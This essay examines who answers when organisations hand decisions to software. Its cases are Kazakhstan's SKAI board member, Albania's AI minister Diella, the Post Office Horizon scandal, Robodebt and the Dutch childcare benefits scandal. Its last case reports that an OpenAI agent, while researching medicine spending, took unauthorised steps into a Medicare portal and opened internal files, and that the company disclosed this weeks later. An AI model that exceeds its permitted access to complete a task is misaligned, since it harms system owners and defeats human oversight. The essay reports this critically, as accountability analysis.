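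In October 2025 Samruk-Kazyna, the sovereign wealth fund that controls much of Kazakhstan's oil, rail and energy industry, announced that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board with a vote. But Kazakhstan's general company law allows only natural persons on a board, so the legal force of SKAI's vote is unclear. One vote changes the outcome only when the other members are almost evenly split, and there is no independent record of that happening. The fund said it had trained SKAI on its own documents, including past board decisions. SKAI may therefore tend to repeat those decisions, in which case its vote would add little.

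### Albania's minister for public tenders

The Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, announced in September 2025 that his new cabinet would include an AI minister called Diella. He said it would award all public tenders and free them completely from corruption. Public contracts have long been a source of scandal in Albania, and the European Union expects the country to tackle corruption before it can join. Τα Νέα's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) quotes Rama telling the New York Times that technology has no friends and doesn't fear reprisals, whereas fair dealing is hard in "a country of cousins".

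Albania's national information agency built the chatbot Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez (2026) in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. Diella first helped people obtain official documents through the government's online portal, and the government later made it a minister. Awarding contracts is much harder, because it means comparing bids and sometimes refusing a company with powerful connections.

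The formal appointment was more modest than the announcement, because the presidential decree on the new government made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running Diella. Reuters reported at the time that the government had given no details of how people would oversee Diella or prevent anyone from manipulating it. There is no independent record of Diella choosing the winner of a tender, or of an official overruling its choice.

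A year later Rama told the United Nations General Assembly that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). This aim is vaguer than awarding every tender, and it would be harder to show that Diella had failed to meet it.

ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that by then investigators were looking into alleged bid-rigging at the agency that developed Diella. The allegation concerns the agency, not a decision by Diella, but it points to a weakness in Rama's argument, because the people who build the software and write the tender requirements can still favour their relatives. If an official writes requirements that only one company can meet, even an incorruptible machine will choose that company.

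The best-documented dispute about Diella is over the use of Anila Bisha's face. Bisha, an actress, had agreed to let the state use her face and voice for the portal's assistant, but says she never agreed to play a minister. She is suing the government and Rama for €1 million, because suing Diella would achieve nothing. Τα Νέα reports that a Tirana court refused to suspend Diella immediately but allowed her case to continue.

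It is hard to find a documented disagreement that any of these four AI systems won. Even Luna's dismissal recommendation came after the company that owned the shop asked a leading question. Ordinary software with no job title has overridden people far more often.

### Horizon and the missing money

Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software, is relevant here because the Post Office put its figures before the word of the sub-postmasters who ran its branches. Horizon did not learn from data or give anyone orders, and people made every decision to prosecute.

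The Court of Appeal's *Josephine Hamilton & Others v Post Office Limited* (2021) explains how the Horizon system was used to check branch accounts. Horizon, which reached branches in 2000, recorded every transaction and calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have. The sub-postmaster then counted what was there. If Horizon showed £20,000 and she counted £17,000, either £3,000 had gone missing or Horizon's figure was wrong. Faults in Horizon could produce this kind of error.

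The subpostmistress couldn't dispute the shortfall within Horizon, and she couldn't start a new trading period without submitting a statement of her accounts. Even if she rang the helpline to challenge the shortfall, the Post Office treated it as an undisputed debt, which she had to pay herself or have deducted from her future income. Some people borrowed to pay. Others couldn't pay and signed false accounts to hide the gap, and the Post Office could then charge them with false accounting.

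Several parties could have overruled Horizon. Fujitsu, which supplied it, kept a record of every keystroke and logs of known faults, and the Post Office had a contractual right to see them. As far as the court knew, the fault logs were not disclosed in any of the 42 prosecutions before it. Fujitsu could also change a branch's data without the sub-postmaster knowing.

The criminal courts could have stopped the prosecutions, but since 2000 English courts had presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. So defendants needed evidence of faults, most of which was in files that only the Post Office and Fujitsu could see. According to the official summary, the Court of Appeal concluded that the Post Office had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof".

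#### How convictions became evidence for Horizon

In 2010 a Post Office manager, Rod Ismay, wrote an internal report defending Horizon. He argued, among other things, that successful prosecutions supported the view that sub-postmasters were guilty and the system was sound. But the courts had convicted sub-postmasters because they trusted Horizon. Each conviction made the next sub-postmaster harder to believe, although it added no new evidence about the software.

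Ismay also considered an independent review. He warned that the Post Office would have to disclose it in court, and that any sign of doubt about the system would mean halting every prosecution. He described the stakes accurately, but they were a very bad reason not to investigate. The Post Office waited until July 2012 to appoint outside investigators, who found that Horizon could be systemically flawed from a user's point of view.

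The Post Office had received many earlier warnings about Horizon. Internal documents from November 2000 show that some of its staff blamed the system for unexplained losses. In 2009 the magazine Computer Weekly published sub-postmasters' accounts, and two members of parliament raised their constituents' cases with the minister. Even so, the Post Office defended Horizon in the High Court until 2019. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* puts the cost of that defence at more than £100 million of taxpayers' money. The Law Gazette reported that the judge compared the company's denials to maintaining that the earth is flat.

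In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions. It upheld the other three because those prosecutions had not depended on Horizon being reliable. In the 39 cases, the only evidence that money was missing was Horizon's figure.

The Post Office may have trusted Horizon partly because the accounts balanced so often. But people mostly challenge a record when it looks wrong, and those records are the most likely to be wrong.

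#### Who answered for it

About 1,000 people were prosecuted over Horizon, and all but 50 to 60 were convicted, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*. The first volume of the final report from the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), chaired by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, covers the effects on those prosecuted and their compensation. BBC's *Post Office scandal had 'disastrous' impact on victims* reports that at least 59 people had contemplated suicide, ten had attempted it, and at least 13 may have died by it.

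Parliament passed a law in 2024 that quashed hundreds of the remaining convictions at once. By 30 September 2026 the Horizon schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Taxpayers have provided the money, and in LBC's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*, the chair of a parliamentary committee complains that Fujitsu still hasn't said how much it will contribute or when.

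Individuals have faced far fewer consequences. Williams, quoted in The Post Office Project, found that some senior and less senior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the early version of Horizon could make such errors. Paula Vennells, a former chief executive, lost her CBE, a national honour, in 2024. Jane MacLeod, the former head of the legal department, faces a disciplinary case over her failure to give oral evidence to the inquiry, not over the prosecutions.

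Police were focusing on 15 suspects and had interviewed 12 of them under caution, according to Rowe in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*. They were still preparing the files prosecutors need before deciding on charges. Police had earlier estimated that the files would be ready in late 2027 or early 2028, more than 25 years after the first convictions.

The people in charge could have found out what was wrong, so this isn't the responsibility gap that Matthias described. Responsibility was instead spread across two companies and two decades. "Lots of people made choices over two decades", the chairman of the Post Office (2025) said in his apology. The sub-postmasters served as a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system they had no power to inspect.

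### Robodebt and the yearly average

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a rule simple enough to apply by hand. People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight because each payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office held only yearly totals. From 2015 to 2019 the government divided those totals by 26 and compared the result with what people had reported.

Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. Her yearly total of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight. Based on that average, she appeared to have hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was claiming, or A$6,500 in total.

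The system then sent her a request to explain the difference. If she didn't reply or couldn't find payslips from several years earlier, it could use the average to calculate a debt. Government staff had previously checked many of these mismatches, sometimes by asking the employer, and Robodebt saved money by shifting that work to people like her who owed nothing.

Horizon's figures were sometimes wrong because the software had faults. Robodebt's arithmetic could be correct, but the scheme mistakenly treated average income as evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Testing the program for bugs would not have found that mistake. Finding it required someone to ask whether the calculation could justify the debt. A lawyer in the social services department did ask, and the department received advice in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way did not fit the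 legislation.

People could appeal, and some won. From 2017, tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal against these rulings, though doing so would have produced a decision from a higher court, and it kept using the method for everyone else. Similarly, a worker who successfully challenges an AI manager's decision might have her record corrected while the rule that produced the error stays in use.

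The government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. In 2021 the Federal Court put the total debts raised against about 433,000 people at A$1.73 billion. About 381,000 of them had paid A$751 million. The government agreed to repay the money, cancel the debts and pay A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

A royal commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, condemned Australia's Robodebt scheme in 2023 as unlawful and unfair. It heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the finding.

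In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service code of conduct 97 times. They included two former department heads, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon. The commission could not punish those who had already left. The national anti-corruption body first declined to investigate six people whom the royal commission had referred to it, but agreed to do so in 2025.

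In The Canberra Times' *New Services Australia boss to face big test at estimates*, the chief executive of Services Australia, the agency that ran the scheme, said it now tests ideas with the public early instead of polishing them in private first. Early testing would probably have helped, since anyone with irregular work could have spotted the problem with averaging.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

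The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. The software involved was closer to modern AI because it learned from past cases. From 2013 the authority used it to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of error or fraud, and one indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Applications with high scores went to an official for checking. The official had formal authority to clear the parent, but received no explanation of the score and had little information on which to base a decision.

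The harm came mainly from how the authority then recovered the money. If parents had failed to pay a small part of their own contribution, or couldn't document it, the authority could demand the entire year's benefit back. A family that had received €15,000 and couldn't account for €500 might owe all of it. Officials also labelled many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent and refused them a manageable repayment plan for that reason. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

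Human decisions contributed to the harm in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, so it is misleading to call it simply an algorithm scandal. In one of the most notorious cases, investigators suspected a childminding agency and stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used it. The model helped to choose whom to investigate, but officials, legislators and judges turned a missing receipt into a ruinous debt. Parents couldn't rebut the original suspicion because nobody would tell them what it was.

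The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of those 300 families in 2017. That year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice. She later became the junior minister responsible for redress.

A junior finance minister resigned in 2019. A parliamentary committee published its findings, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month, two months before an election was due. Its prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election and led the next government. The data protection authority, also a state body, fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data. Prosecutors did not bring a criminal case, partly because public bodies have immunity for tasks that only the state can perform. The state has recognised more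 than 40,000 affected parents, who can each receive at least €30,000.

### An OpenAI agent on a Medicare portal

Services Australia also runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. On 18 June 2026, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI gained access to non-public statistics on a Medicare portal. The agent was an advanced AI system choosing its own actions, unlike Horizon and Robodebt.

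While testing an unreleased model, OpenAI asked the agent to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the state of Victoria, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. When the agent had trouble finding the figures, it took unauthorised steps and opened internal files. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent reached medical records or data on individual patients.

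The company had delegated a research question, not a senior role. But the agent put its task ahead of the restrictions on somebody else's system, and no person had decided that it should. Services Australia could have objected or shut the agent out if it had noticed.

OpenAI learnt of the access in August, while reviewing its training incidents, and emailed the government at a publicly available address on 10 September, 12 weeks after the access occurred (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the matter public later that month.

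OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, after Sam Altman, who runs the company, had declined to appear. Kwon gave two reasons for the delay. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports him saying that staff had also treated the matter as technical and looked for technical people to tell. Kwon accepted that neither reason was good enough.

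Kwon said OpenAI would now notify those affected at once, even with partial information. The company also monitors models in real time during testing, with an alarm if one uses the internet improperly. He said this had let OpenAI tell the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. That is much faster than 12 weeks, but it is one case and the figure is OpenAI's own.

Unlike Air Canada with its chatbot, Kwon did not try to pass responsibility to the agent. More worryingly, he agreed in his evidence that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't sent the email. Sub-postmasters faced a similar problem with Fujitsu's fault logs, because the party that might be at fault controlled the best evidence. OpenAI disclosed its evidence much sooner than the Post Office did, but the Australian government still had to rely on the company to look for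 and report it.

At the time of the hearing, OpenAI had faced no legal penalty. The government had set up a task force and was considering whether the access broke Australian law and whether to make companies report such incidents. OpenAI said it would welcome a reporting rule. Information Age reports that the company has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents in which its agents did things their users had not intended.

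### The cases side by side

| Case | What the organisation delegated | Who could overrule it | Whose word prevailed | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | By the firm's account, a veto on investments | The partners | No independent record | No known case |
| Tang Yu | Analysis and routine work, under a chief executive's title | No independent record | No independent record | No known case |
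| SKAI | One announced board vote | The other board members, by majority | No independent record | No known case |
| Diella | Announced as all public tenders, with no record of any award | Rama, who was responsible for running it | No independent record for tenders | The government and Rama, in the actress's lawsuit |
| Horizon | Calculating what each branch should hold | Post Office managers and the courts | Horizon's, for most of two decades | Taxpayers, with criminal investigations unfinished |
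| Robodebt | Calculating debts from average income | Government staff, tribunals and courts | The calculation's, unless the person could disprove it | The government, which repaid the money, and 12 officials found in breach of the code |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Choosing which parents to check | Officials and courts | The tax authority's | The state, through compensation, and a cabinet that resigned |
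| Medicare portal | A research question | OpenAI, and Services Australia if it had noticed | Nobody had the chance to object | OpenAI, by apology, with legal reviews unfinished |

The table overrepresents cases that attracted public attention. Horizon, Robodebt and the Dutch scandal are in it because they went badly enough to cause an official inquiry, while VITAL, Tang Yu, SKAI and Diella are in it because their owners wanted publicity. Software also calculates wages, taxes and bank interest for hundreds of millions of people, mostly without harming them and therefore without prompting an inquiry.

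The selection also hides failures. In 2005 Horizon would not have appeared in a table like this, because the courts were still convicting sub-postmasters and, according to the official record, the system was reliably detecting theft. To estimate how often an automated system is wrong, an organisation would have to check a random sample of the system's decisions, including unchallenged ones, against evidence that the system did not produce.
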